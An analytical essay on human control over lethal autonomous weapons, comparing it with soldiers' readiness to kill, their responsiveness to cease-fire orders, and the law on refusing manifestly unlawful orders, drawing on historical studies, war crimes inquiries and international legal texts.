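# Human control over lethal autonomous weapons, and why armed forces want personnel who can refuse orders

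## Basic terms of command, autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, mainly to address whether the people who use them can keep them within the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which governs the use of force in armed conflict. Armed forces have a related and much older problem with soldiers, because they need people who will kill on command, stop on command, and refuse criminal commands. Soldiers can fail to do any one of these even when they reliably do the other two.

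Suppose a commander orders a patrol to destroy a truck at the edge of a village because it has been bringing ammunition to an enemy position. As the gunner takes aim, three children come out of a house and start playing beside the truck. The patrol leader tells the gunner to wait and radios the commander about the children. The commander may call off the attack or have the patrol wait until the children leave. A worse commander might order the patrol to fire at once and make sure the children are killed too.

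The commander could instead send an autonomous weapon, a small aircraft with a warhead. Before launch, somebody loads it with a description of the truck's outline and perhaps its heat. The aircraft circles the district until its sensor picks up an object that fits the description, and the same three children are beside that object. The outcome then depends on choices that people made hours or years earlier. If the software has no category for children, their presence makes no difference. Somebody who is watching can call the aircraft back, but only if there is a radio link. If the commander wanted the children dead, nothing in the aircraft would prevent the attack unless a designer had built in a safeguard.

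The two versions separate three abilities that people ordinarily group together as "discipline" or "control". The first is attacking when ordered. In a soldier, this depends on readiness to kill, meaning how willing and quick the soldier is to use lethal force when ordered or permitted to. The second is stopping when ordered, which is part of a wider capacity called responsiveness, the ability to change or stop an attack on command or when the facts change. The patrol leader who waits because children have appeared is responsive before any order comes over the radio. The third is refusing an order that nobody should obey, such as the order to shoot the children, which a soldier has a legal duty to disobey.

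A soldier who refuses an order to fire is disobeying, unlike one who stops firing on command, though in both cases nobody fires. An army could train its troops to cease fire on command and still have nobody who would refuse to take part in a massacre. It could also have troops who would refuse on grounds of conscience but whom no order can reach once the shooting has started.

Orders come to the patrol through a chain of command, the line of authority that runs from a government through its officers to the soldier with the weapon. Reports pass back up the chain, and commanders answer for how they direct the people below them. An autonomous weapon cannot answer for anything, so it is not a link in this chain, and somebody in the chain has to answer for what the aircraft does to the truck. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that the law of war puts obligations on states, parties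 to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". That text is a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Under the draft, states should operate these weapons within "a responsible chain of command and control" and be able to deactivate them in good time.

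### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of the law of war apply to the truck. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The truck is a military objective because of what the enemy is using it for, and that use can end. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a civilian bus that carried troops for a time and then returned to purely civilian use before the strike. A patrol might notice the change, but a weapon that matches the shape of a bus would not. This is one reason the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

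Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The children's presence therefore does not automatically make the attack unlawful. If the truck holds a few crates of rifle ammunition, their deaths would plainly be excessive. If it holds a rocket that a crew is about to fire into a crowded city, the answer is much less clear, and somebody has to weigh the expected harm to the children against the military advantage of destroying the rocket. Proportionality is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack can be lawful even if its results are terrible.

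Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that many but not all states have joined, sets out these duties. Because of the duty to cancel, responsiveness matters for legal reasons as well as for military efficiency.

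Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, distinguishes four parts of verification in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026): gathering information about the target, judging how reliable that information is, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. The patrol can do all four while looking at the truck. With an autonomous weapon, people decide before launch which kinds of object are lawful targets, and the machine does the rest over the battlefield. Sari argues that having classified mobile rocket launchers as military objectives is no use if the object under the sensor is an ice-cream van.

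Lawyers disagree about whether only humans may make the legal judgments an attack requires. The ICRC, as Sari describes its position, reserves these judgments to humans, so the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari objects that there is no particular target to verify at that point, so either a person or the machine must carry out part of the duty later. He concedes that current systems cannot weigh proportionality, so a weapon that cannot refer the decision to a human would have to break off its attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property. That rule would resolve the case of the truck if the aircraft could detect the children.

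### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, regardless of its appearance or how sophisticated its software is. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States defended this approach by arguing that the important issue is whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. A definition based on levels of machine sophistication would become outdated as technology advances. An autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026. Read literally, the definition covers even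 land mines, but the directive does not apply to them, according to the summary of its scope on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards.

The description of the truck stored in the weapon is a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines this as "the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force". The commander who launches the aircraft has therefore chosen a kind of thing to attack, within some area and for some length of time. Which truck the aircraft hits, and when, depends on what passes under the sensor.

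A remotely piloted drone may look identical to an autonomous one in the sky, but a person watches the picture from its camera and decides whether to fire. A homing missile steers itself for the last part of its flight, but it is not autonomous in this sense either if a person chose its target beforehand. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists many tasks that machines can take over in an attack, including tracking, ranking targets and timing the shot. A weapon can perform several of these tasks and still strike only targets that a human selected.

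Decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for a human to approve, are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Such a system may process far more information than any autonomous weapon, but it does not attack anything itself. A person accepts or rejects each proposal, and other people or weapons carry out the strike. The distinction therefore depends on how carefully that person reviews the proposals. If an officer accepts every target on a list after a glance, a human has formally chosen each one, but in practice the machine has made the choice. Disputes about cases like this led to the demand for "meaningful human control", the contested standard that humans must control the use of force in substance as well as in form.

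### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human's position by reference to a loop, the cycle that runs from detecting a target to attacking it.

A human *in the loop* approves each attack. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, normally works this way. A crew on the ground watches the target through the aircraft's sensors, and a crew member must release each missile.

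A human *on the loop* supervises the weapon and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself while sailors stand by to halt it. A crew that had to approve every burst might fire too late. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed such weapons for the local defence of crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers, but did not allow them to select humans as targets. Fast attacks also limit the supervisor, who can intervene only while the engagement lasts.

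With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. Sari's example in the Lieber Institute article is the Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target) from Israel Aerospace Industries. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off without an order from a commander. Humans still have a part in the attack, because they build the library, set how close a match must be, and choose the area before launch.

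Official statements about the loop can mislead. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that American policy does not contain. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported, in an article NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that American targeting doctrine describes in-the-loop systems as current practice and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the usual terms, this would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a phrase that does not specify which decisions are critical.

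### The unsettled definition

States have not agreed on a binding international definition of an autonomous weapon. The CCW's expert group came close on 4 September 2026, when it adopted by consensus a report containing a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair called the passage "a working characterization", according to the automatic United Nations transcript of that day's session, and Türkiye stated for the record that it considered the passage merely descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. In November the parties extended the group's talks by two years without deciding whether they should lead to a treaty.

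Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the definition used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on these weapons, gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. Under the American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself. A wider definition, based only on what the missile is able to do, would count it as autonomous in both cases. Some states, including France, have reserved the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation. This missile cannot do that, so under their narrower definition it would not be autonomous in either case.

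The September text leans towards the wider view, since the chair explained that a system's capabilities are what matter. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system finds its own targets. Four known tanks on a known road may therefore count as a specific group, and "any tank in this valley" as a category.

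The group dropped "identify" from "identify, select and engage" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, records the worry that the extra word would narrow the description. If a machine has to perform all three functions to count, a state might give a person a token part in identification and declare the weapon outside the rules. The American wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update its directive, with a review every year.

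### The two arguments

One argument is that training and combat can make soldiers so ready to kill that they no longer respond to orders or to the situation in front of them. Their commander has then lost control of the force, so armed forces have military reasons, as well as legal and moral ones, to want personnel who can hold back and refuse orders.

The argument for human control is that a weapon which selects its own targets may attack something its commander never meant to hit, may be impossible to recall, and may carry out a criminal order as readily as a lawful one. Armed forces should therefore want effective human control over autonomous weapons for the same reasons that they want soldiers who can refuse orders.

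## Readiness to kill, and soldiers who no longer respond to orders

The claim that an army can make its soldiers too ready to kill has four premises:

1. Most people are reluctant to kill, and armies train recruits to overcome that reluctance.
2. The training works, so that soldiers who have had it fire more readily at the enemy.
3. Past some point, greater readiness to kill weakens a soldier's attention to orders to stop and to changes in the situation.
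4. A soldier past that point is a danger to the force.

The people who supplied these premises were mostly arguing for something else. S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who became an army historian in the Second World War, produced the figures behind the claim that soldiers are reluctant to kill. Dave Grossman, a retired American officer and psychologist, based his account of military training on those figures. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, gives the fullest description of how a soldier can stop responding to orders, but he does not blame training.

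Most of the published debate is about soldiers' reluctance to kill, but the argument could hold even if recruits had none. An army might still make them so quick to shoot that they stopped responding to orders. The argument does require that readiness to kill makes soldiers less responsive to orders, and that claim has been tested much less.

### Reluctance to fire

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall advised infantry commanders to expect no more than a quarter of their men to strike a real blow against the enemy. Elsewhere in the book he put the average at 15 per cent. As Fredric Smoler recounts in American Heritage (1989), this figure counted every man who fired at the enemy at all, with any weapon, during a whole engagement. Marshall offered several explanations for the low figure, including fear and passivity, but the one that lasted was that civilisation had taught the ordinary man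 a horror of aggression that "stays his trigger finger".

Marshall said he had learned this by assembling the survivors of infantry companies soon after a battle and questioning them as a group, spending two to four days on each company. Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, tried to find the data. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, showed that Marshall had hinted that he commanded infantry in combat, although his service file records no such command. The findings about the interviews, which American Heritage also reports, are more serious. Marshall gave the number of companies as about 400, then 603, then a little over 500. At the pace he described, even 400 would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. His assistant John Westover, who usually sat in, could not remember him ever asking who had fired. The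 surviving notebooks contain no tallies. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) reports similar testimony from an interview with Frank Brennan, who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953 as a young lieutenant. Brennan admired Marshall's method, which was to sit in a bunker with half a dozen tired men, ask where they had been and what they had seen, and piece the fight together from their answers. Marshall took few notes. Firing came up now and then, and Brennan, unlike Westover, remembered Marshall occasionally asking directly who had fired, but Marshall did not press the matter or ask each man about it. Chambers thinks Marshall's famous ratio was probably a guess. Brennan recalled at least two or three of these sessions, but they all took place years after *Men Against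 Fire*, so his memories cannot establish what Marshall did in Europe.

Marshall's lack of data does not prove that soldiers fired, so the Canadian historian Robert Engen looked for evidence that they did. In an essay first printed in 2008, Engen (2023) describes reading more than 150 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in shortly after combat in 1944 and 1945. None of the officers reported a general failure to fire, though a few mentioned exhausted men or new replacements who took little part. Officers commonly complained that soldiers fired too much, which wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. They were writing to improve the army's training during the war, and it is hard to believe that they overlooked three-quarters of their riflemen doing nothing. The questionnaires cover only Canadians, so Marshall might still have been right about some American companies,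 but he had claimed to describe soldiers everywhere.

Even if Marshall's numbers were correct, they would not show a reluctance to kill, as Engen (2011) points out in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. Marshall could have seen each company in only one action, so he could not tell whether the same men held back every time. Soldiers also have many other reasons not to fire, such as fear, exhaustion, the lack of a visible target, or orders to hold their fire. Canadian training stressed holding fire, and an army memorandum of May 1944 told soldiers to wait, and then to wait again, even when they were frantically excited. Marshall would have counted a company that followed this training perfectly as men who could not bring themselves to kill.

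Russell Glenn worried that if Marshall's ratio had any truth in it, the American army of the 1980s might have the same problem. In 1987 he therefore surveyed 258 men who had served in Vietnam with the 1st Cavalry Division. In his summary, published by HistoryNet, only nine said they had never fired on the enemy. Since men might hesitate to admit this, he also asked about their comrades. The veterans estimated that in any given engagement about 84 per cent of soldiers with rifles and other individual weapons fired, and about 90 per cent of those on machine guns.

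The remaining 16 per cent included squad leaders directing others, medics, radio operators, men at the back of a column who would have hit their friends, and men whose rifles had jammed. Four in five of the veterans who explained why a comrade had not fired mentioned fear, but they said that it usually passed, sometimes within the same fight. They rarely mentioned moral objections. One platoon's medic refused to carry a weapon, said that he would not fire even if the enemy overran them, and kept the platoon's respect. Although the veterans came from a single division and were recalling events some two decades old, their accounts are far better evidence than Marshall left, and they indicate that reluctance to kill was a minor reason for soldiers not firing.

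Grossman holds that the reluctance is inborn, a resistance in the midbrain that humans share with other species. Engen replies that other species kill their own kind quite often. Jane Goodall watched one band of chimpanzees exterminate another in the 1970s, and wolves and lions also kill their own. He also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which most subjects gave what they took to be lethal shocks because an experimenter told them to. Engen accepts that people have some resistance to killing, but he traces it to upbringing and ethical thought. The argument depends only on some resistance existing, since an army could train away a learned scruple as well as an inborn one.

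### Grossman's account of training

Grossman's 1998 article *Why are kids shooting their classmates?*, written after a school shooting in his home town in Arkansas, describes four methods armies use to make killing easier.

Military training begins with brutalisation. Instructors shout at recruits, shave their heads, dress them alike and exhaust them, so that they lose their old norms and accept violence as normal.

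Classical conditioning, which made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a bell, can be used to make people associate violence with pleasure. Grossman's example is the Japanese army in China, which had a few soldiers bayonet bound prisoners while many others watched and cheered, and then gave the spectators drink, a good meal and access to the women it held in sexual slavery. He says modern American training hardly uses this method because it is so repugnant.

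Grossman's argument rests mainly on operant conditioning. Soldiers in the Second World War practised on bull's-eye targets. Later soldiers had a fraction of a second to fire at man-shaped silhouettes that popped up without warning. A silhouette fell when hit, which rewarded the shot. Grossman argues that after hundreds of repetitions, a soldier who sees an armed man appear will shoot before thinking, much as a badly frightened pilot who has drilled in a simulator still does the right thing in a real emergency.

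The last method is the role model, usually the drill sergeant, whom recruits learn to imitate.

Grossman cites firing rates as proof that this training works. He says that 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen fired in the Second World War, about 55 per cent in Korea and over 90 per cent in Vietnam. All three figures go back to Marshall. Glenn's survey supports a figure close to the one for Vietnam, but without a sound figure for the Second World War there is no rise to explain. The Korean figure is a problem even for people who trust Marshall, because, as Jordan (2002) remarks in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the supposed jump to 55 per cent came in a period known for lax training and poor instruction. Grossman also attributes 75 to 80 per cent of shooting on the modern battlefield to stimulus-response training, but his article cites no study for this.

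Practice on realistic targets probably affects how fast soldiers shoot. Nobody can tell from these numbers how large the effect is, or whether it comes from overcoming a moral reluctance to kill or from being better at a difficult task.

*Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005), an article on a military ethics blog, accepts everything Grossman says about reflexes but does not treat the training as a threat to command. It calls training for reflexive killing appropriate and morally permissible, and says the harm comes after the battle, when soldiers who killed without reflection begin to reflect and cannot justify to themselves what they did. It recommends that officers explain in advance why the killing is justified.

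Grossman thinks armies build in a safeguard. *Are Video Games Teaching Children to Kill?*, a Literary Hub extract from a book he wrote with Kristine Paulsen, calls discipline a second safety catch. A recruit who fires at the wrong moment on the range, or even points the rifle the wrong way, gets into serious trouble, and so learns when not to shoot as well as how to shoot. Grossman and Paulsen add that American veterans of the major wars since 1917 have been less likely to go to prison than non-veterans of the same age and sex. This is weak evidence about how soldiers behave in battle, because armies reject many recruits with criminal records, and a man who lives peacefully after a war may have ignored a cease-fire during it.

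The better point in the extract is that what soldiers are conditioned to do depends on the targets they train with. If every figure that pops up on the range is a target, trainees learn to shoot at whatever pops up. If some figures are holding a child or raising their hands, and trainees are punished for hitting them, they learn to look first. An instructor can drill both responses to the same speed. Readiness to kill therefore need not make soldiers less responsive, and whether it does depends partly on what the training rewards.

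### Soldiers who could not stop

The plainest case of soldiers ignoring an order to stop firing comes from Marshall's own material. He was there when American troops took Makin Island, in the Pacific, in November 1943, and the army later published an edited version of his manuscript on the battle. According to American Heritage, it contains complaints about "trigger-happy" men. Just after one dawn, an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were a hundred and fifty Japanese in the trees. Men around him opened fire on bushes and treetops. The engineer then admitted that he had seen nobody and only heard shooting. Others shouted to the men to cease fire, but the firing continued.

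The men on Makin were new to battle. No one had conditioned them by Grossman's methods, which by his own account came later, and nothing suggests that they were unusually willing to kill. They fired because they were frightened. Wartime research on American soldiers by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer found the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Engen, replacements more often made the mistake of shooting before they could see a target than of freezing or hanging back, and experienced soldiers made all of these mistakes less often. This evidence suggests that soldiers get better at holding their fire as they get better at fighting, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

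Training soldiers to overcome their reluctance to fire can nonetheless do harm. Spiller tells of an American lieutenant, new to Vietnam in 1971, who walked into an ambush with a South Vietnamese patrol. The experienced soldiers took cover and tried to locate the enemy, but the lieutenant jumped up and emptied his magazine until an American captain tackled him. He explained that his instructors had told him an officer must set an example at once because only a quarter of troops fire, a claim that may never have been true.

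Shay describes a different failure, in men who had seen a great deal of combat. In *Achilles in Vietnam* he compares his patients' stories with Homer's account of Achilles, and uses the Norse word "berserk" for a state he finds in both. *Berserk*, a 2012 post on the blog Deliberately Considered, quotes his explanation. Shay says restraint always involves attending to several possibilities at once. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway has to consider that it may be a fighter, a farmer or a friend. In the berserk state his attention narrows to a single destructive aim, and he can no longer tell civilians from combatants, or even comrades from enemies. He feels no fear or pain and disregards his own safety. One of Shay's patients was in this state when his own men tied him up and took him to the rear. He had no clear memory of it, but suspected he had become a serious threat to them.

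The berserk soldier Shay describes fits the argument because he is entirely ready to kill, he doesn't respond to orders or facts, and his comrades have to treat him as a danger. Shay adds that such a soldier most often ends up dead or maimed himself. He traces the state to commanders who betrayed the soldier's sense of what is right and to the death of a close comrade, causes that have little to do with drill. Grief alone was not enough, but superiors in Vietnam often told men to get even instead of being sad. A summary of the book on a medical humanities site at NYU also gives betrayal by senior officers and repressed grief as the roots. Shay worked from the memories of men with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder, years after the events. He had no comparison group of soldiers who suffered the same losses and kept their restraint, so his work shows that the state exists but not how common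 it is.

The label is also easy to overuse. The blog post appeared four days after an American sergeant killed sixteen villagers, nine of them children, in the Afghan district of Panjwai, and suggests that Shay's chapter may explain the crime. But the sergeant left his base, walked more than a mile and forced his way into three houses. Those actions could fit a planned attack as well as a state in which a man is blind to everything but destruction.

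In a later paper for lawyers who defend veterans, Shay (2022) comes closer to claiming that experience of killing weakens obedience. He writes that people in prolonged ground combat learn, among other things, to respond instantly and skilfully with lethal force and to regard fixed rules as possible threats. A veteran who has seen somebody die because a rule was followed has reason to distrust other rules. But Shay's list also includes controlling violent members of one's own group, so long combat evidently teaches some soldiers to restrain others, as the men who tied up his patient did.

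### Anger, combat exposure and ethics training

In 2006 a US Army mental health team gave an anonymous survey to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or damaged property when there was no need. Those who reported high levels of anger, had seen heavy combat, or screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as the others to report mistreatment.

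The result fits Shay's account better than Grossman's, because everyone in the sample had been through similar basic training and they differed in what had happened to them since. But the survey was taken at one moment, so it can't establish whether anger leads soldiers to mistreat civilians or a bad deployment produces both the anger and the mistreatment. The team also didn't ask whether soldiers stopped firing when told to, and a soldier who mistreats prisoners may still obey a cease-fire.

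The other survey, published by Christopher Warner and colleagues in the *Lancet* in 2011, tested whether ethics training could reduce misconduct in a deployed brigade. Midway through the deployment, leaders used film clips to start discussions of battlefield ethics with their own soldiers. The researchers compared the answers of 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with those of 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted to needlessly damaging private property fell from about 14 to 5 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The amount of combat soldiers had seen was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict misconduct once the researchers allowed for combat exposure.

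The study had no comparison brigade that went without the training, and soldiers who have just taken an ethics class know which answers their officers want. Conditions in Iraq were also changing quickly at the time. If even half of the improvement was real, though, leaders can strengthen restraint in soldiers who are already trained, armed and at war without making them less willing to fight.

### The Tarnak Farm bombing

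In April 2002 two American F-16s were flying home from a night patrol over Afghanistan when their pilots saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar. It came from Canadian infantry on a training exercise at Tarnak Farm. Nobody had told the pilots about the exercise. One of them, Major Harry Schmidt, asked permission to fire his cannon at the position. The controller told him to stand by, then to hold fire while he found out more. Schmidt then said he was attacking in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb. It killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

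Schmidt invoked an exception to his orders rather than ceasing to respond to them, which weakens what first looks like the argument's best single case. He was highly trained, and he killed soldiers on his own side after being told to hold fire. Pilots had a standing right to defend themselves, however, and he said he believed the fire was aimed at his flight leader. The general who reprimanded him in 2004 rejected the excuse because Schmidt had disregarded the controller and could have flown away from the danger. An exception for self-defence leaves the final decision to the person with the weapon, and somebody eager to attack will find it easier to believe that he is under attack.

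Schmidt's lawyers argued that dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, might have impaired both pilots' judgement. The Air Force issued the drug, which its crews called "go pills", to keep pilots awake on long missions, and both men had taken it. The Air Force rejected the lawyers' argument and said that pilots had used such drugs safely for decades.

One bombing cannot settle whether the pills impaired the pilots' judgement. The pilots were also tired, badly briefed and flying in the dark, and there is no way to test what they would have done without the pills. Fatigue impairs judgement too, so a tired pilot without the drug might have done worse. The dispute does expose a gap in how armed forces might assess any drug or device meant to enhance soldiers. Wakefulness and reaction speed are easy to measure, but they don't show whether a pilot will wait for the controller's answer. A drug could improve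 both while leaving the pilot no more willing to wait, or less so.

### Atrocities by disciplined soldiers

The main objection to the argument is that the soldiers most ready to kill are often the most disciplined, and that many atrocities come from too much obedience. In Stouffer's research, experienced troops held their fire better than new ones. Engen adds that soldiers in support units, who do little of the fighting, appear more likely than combat troops to plunder, abuse civilians and kill prisoners. He relies on the Israeli military psychologist Ben Shalit, who found many times more breaches of the military code among Israeli support troops than among combat troops. Such breaches include many nonviolent offences, so the figure is weaker evidence about atrocities than Engen suggests. Still, if close combat and hard training were the main causes of uncontrolled killing, it should be more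 common in combat units than in support units. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, many of them under orders.

The Australian inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton, which reported in 2020, investigated some of the world's most thoroughly trained soldiers. It found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, including prisoners and civilians, and that 25 Australian personnel were involved. "Credible information" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The inquiry judged that none of the killings was a mistake made under pressure in battle. Some patrol commanders had ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then placed weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like legitimate targets.

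Soldiers in these patrols planted evidence, which berserk soldiers would not do. The junior men obeyed their immediate superiors. The inquiry described a warrior culture in which patrol commanders, mostly sergeants and corporals, had enormous prestige, while the officers above them did not find out what the patrols were doing or did not ask. The higher command had lost control of the force, although discipline within each patrol remained tight. Willingness to kill had become a way to earn a place in the group, so a recruit who wanted to belong had a strong reason to comply.

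This complicates the argument but does not refute it. Brereton's findings link an ethos of killing to a loss of control by the people who were supposed to have it. But that control was lost through loyalty and secrecy, so an army that looked only for soldiers who ignore cease-fire orders would have missed the problem.

The question has become more pressing in the United States. In September 2025 Pete Hegseth, as defence secretary, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and later that month he told generals and admirals that he was doing away with overbearing rules of engagement. He argued that such rules make soldiers hesitate and get them killed. This does happen, and Shay's patients would have recognised it. Retired military lawyers answered that legal rules help commanders control a force, and that soldiers who believe nobody is enforcing the rules are harder to command. The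 evidence from Iraq and Australia supports the lawyers on this point, although in neither case had a government loosened the rules across a whole army.

### Whether there is a threshold

A threshold would be a level of readiness to kill beyond which soldiers become much worse at stopping. To find one, researchers would have to measure readiness to kill and the ability to stop in the same soldiers as they went through training and combat. None of the studies above did this. The surveys in Iraq covered anger and misconduct, Glenn asked who fired, and Shay listened to men long after they had fought.

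Shay's berserk state looks most like a threshold, since he believes that entering it changes a person for ever. But even he found it hard to say where the state begins. Bookforum's *Hard Corps* quotes him as saying that a soldier who routs the enemy single-handed is probably on "the ambiguous borderline between heroism and a blood-crazed, berserk state". Armies give such men their highest medals. An officer who watches a soldier charge a machine gun alone cannot tell whether the soldier is berserk until he calls him back and sees whether he obeys.

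The evidence that soldiers gradually become less responsive to orders as they become readier to kill is poor, and Stouffer's seasoned soldiers count against it. Readiness and responsiveness are more likely separate qualities that good training can raise together, and particular conditions probably damage responsiveness at any level of training. New soldiers lose it through fear, while experienced soldiers seem to lose it through grief, anger and long exposure to combat, above all when their leaders encourage revenge. The commander whose gunner is aiming at the truck beside the children would therefore learn more from how long the gunner has been fighting, and whether he lost a friend that week, than from his scores on the range.

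## Refusing unlawful orders, and why armed forces want soldiers who can

Suppose the gunner beside the truck is rested, has lost no friends, and would stop firing as soon as his commander told him to. If the commander orders him to shoot the children, their lives depend on whether the gunner refuses. The law requires him to refuse, but only if an order is obviously illegal, and he bears the risk of misjudging that.

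### The law of superior orders

In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted a summary of the principles that the Nuremberg tribunal had applied to the leaders of Nazi Germany. Principle IV holds a person responsible even if he acted on the order of his government or a superior, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* notes that this differs slightly from Article 8 of the tribunal's Charter. Article 8 did not mention moral choice, and it ruled out orders as a defence and let the judges consider them only when deciding the sentence.

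The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, is more lenient. Its Article 33, reproduced in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, begins with the same general rule but makes an exception when the accused was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was "not manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the exception matters mainly for war crimes.

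The exception was a compromise between two camps at the Rome negotiations, which the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes. One held that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful, so nobody can have a legal obligation to obey it. On this view a soldier escapes punishment only if the order amounted to duress or necessity, or misled him about the facts or the law. The other wanted the order itself to excuse him under certain conditions. Until his death in 2024, Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, defended what the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) calls the "no defence" school.

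The two positions lead to the same verdict in most cases. They differ when a soldier understands what he is doing but wrongly believes it is legal because an officer ordered it. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders coercive orders*, defends an excuse for this soldier. He distinguishes orders that coerce from orders that guide, and argues that Article 33 covers instinctive obedience, which an army has deliberately trained into its members. On his account, an order can make the soldier less blameworthy but never makes the crime right.

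Article 33 covers how a court treats a soldier who has already obeyed an order. Rule 154 of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law sets out his duty when he receives one: "Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order." The study presents its rules as binding on states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the president's rules for military trials, a soldier who acted on orders has a defence unless he knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A soldier who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so at his own risk, and the court may infer that the order was lawful. That inference does not extend to a "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime.

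Section 11 of the German Soldiers Act requires soldiers to obey their superiors completely, conscientiously and at once, but a soldier who ignores an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose has not disobeyed. Soldiers must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who carries out such an order is guilty only if he recognised the crime or if it was obvious from the circumstances he knew. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) describes how Italy moved away from an older law of obedience. Italy's current code obliges soldiers to refuse manifestly criminal orders.

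The table gives the soldier's position under rules like the American ones.

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience, even if he sincerely thought it unlawful |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Excused, unless he knew | No offence, if a military judge later agrees that it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Guilty of the crime | No offence, and he has done his duty |

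The middle row shows why "manifestly" sets such a high bar. An order to kill the children for its own sake is plainly unlawful and belongs in the bottom row. An order to destroy the truck at once, with the children beside it, may belong in any of the three rows, depending on what the truck is carrying and what the commander knows about it. The gunner may know neither. If he obeys and the attack turns out to have been disproportionate, he probably has a defence. If he refuses and the truck held a rocket aimed at a city, he has committed an offence and people may have died because of it. A soldier who thinks only about his own legal safety will therefore obey whenever he is in doubt.

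Australia's version of Article 33, which the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order* reproduces, puts an evidential burden on a soldier who raises the defence. He must point to evidence that makes the defence a reasonable possibility before the prosecution has to disprove it.

Mark Osiel, an American legal scholar, argued in *Obeying Orders* (1999) that the manifest-illegality rule excuses too many soldiers. Most war crimes are less obvious than a massacre of children, and many look like ordinary military work to the person carrying them out. He would prefer to ask whether the soldier's mistake was reasonable. That test would cover more crimes, but it would also require a nineteen-year-old to reason about the law in the middle of a fight, which the current rule avoids.

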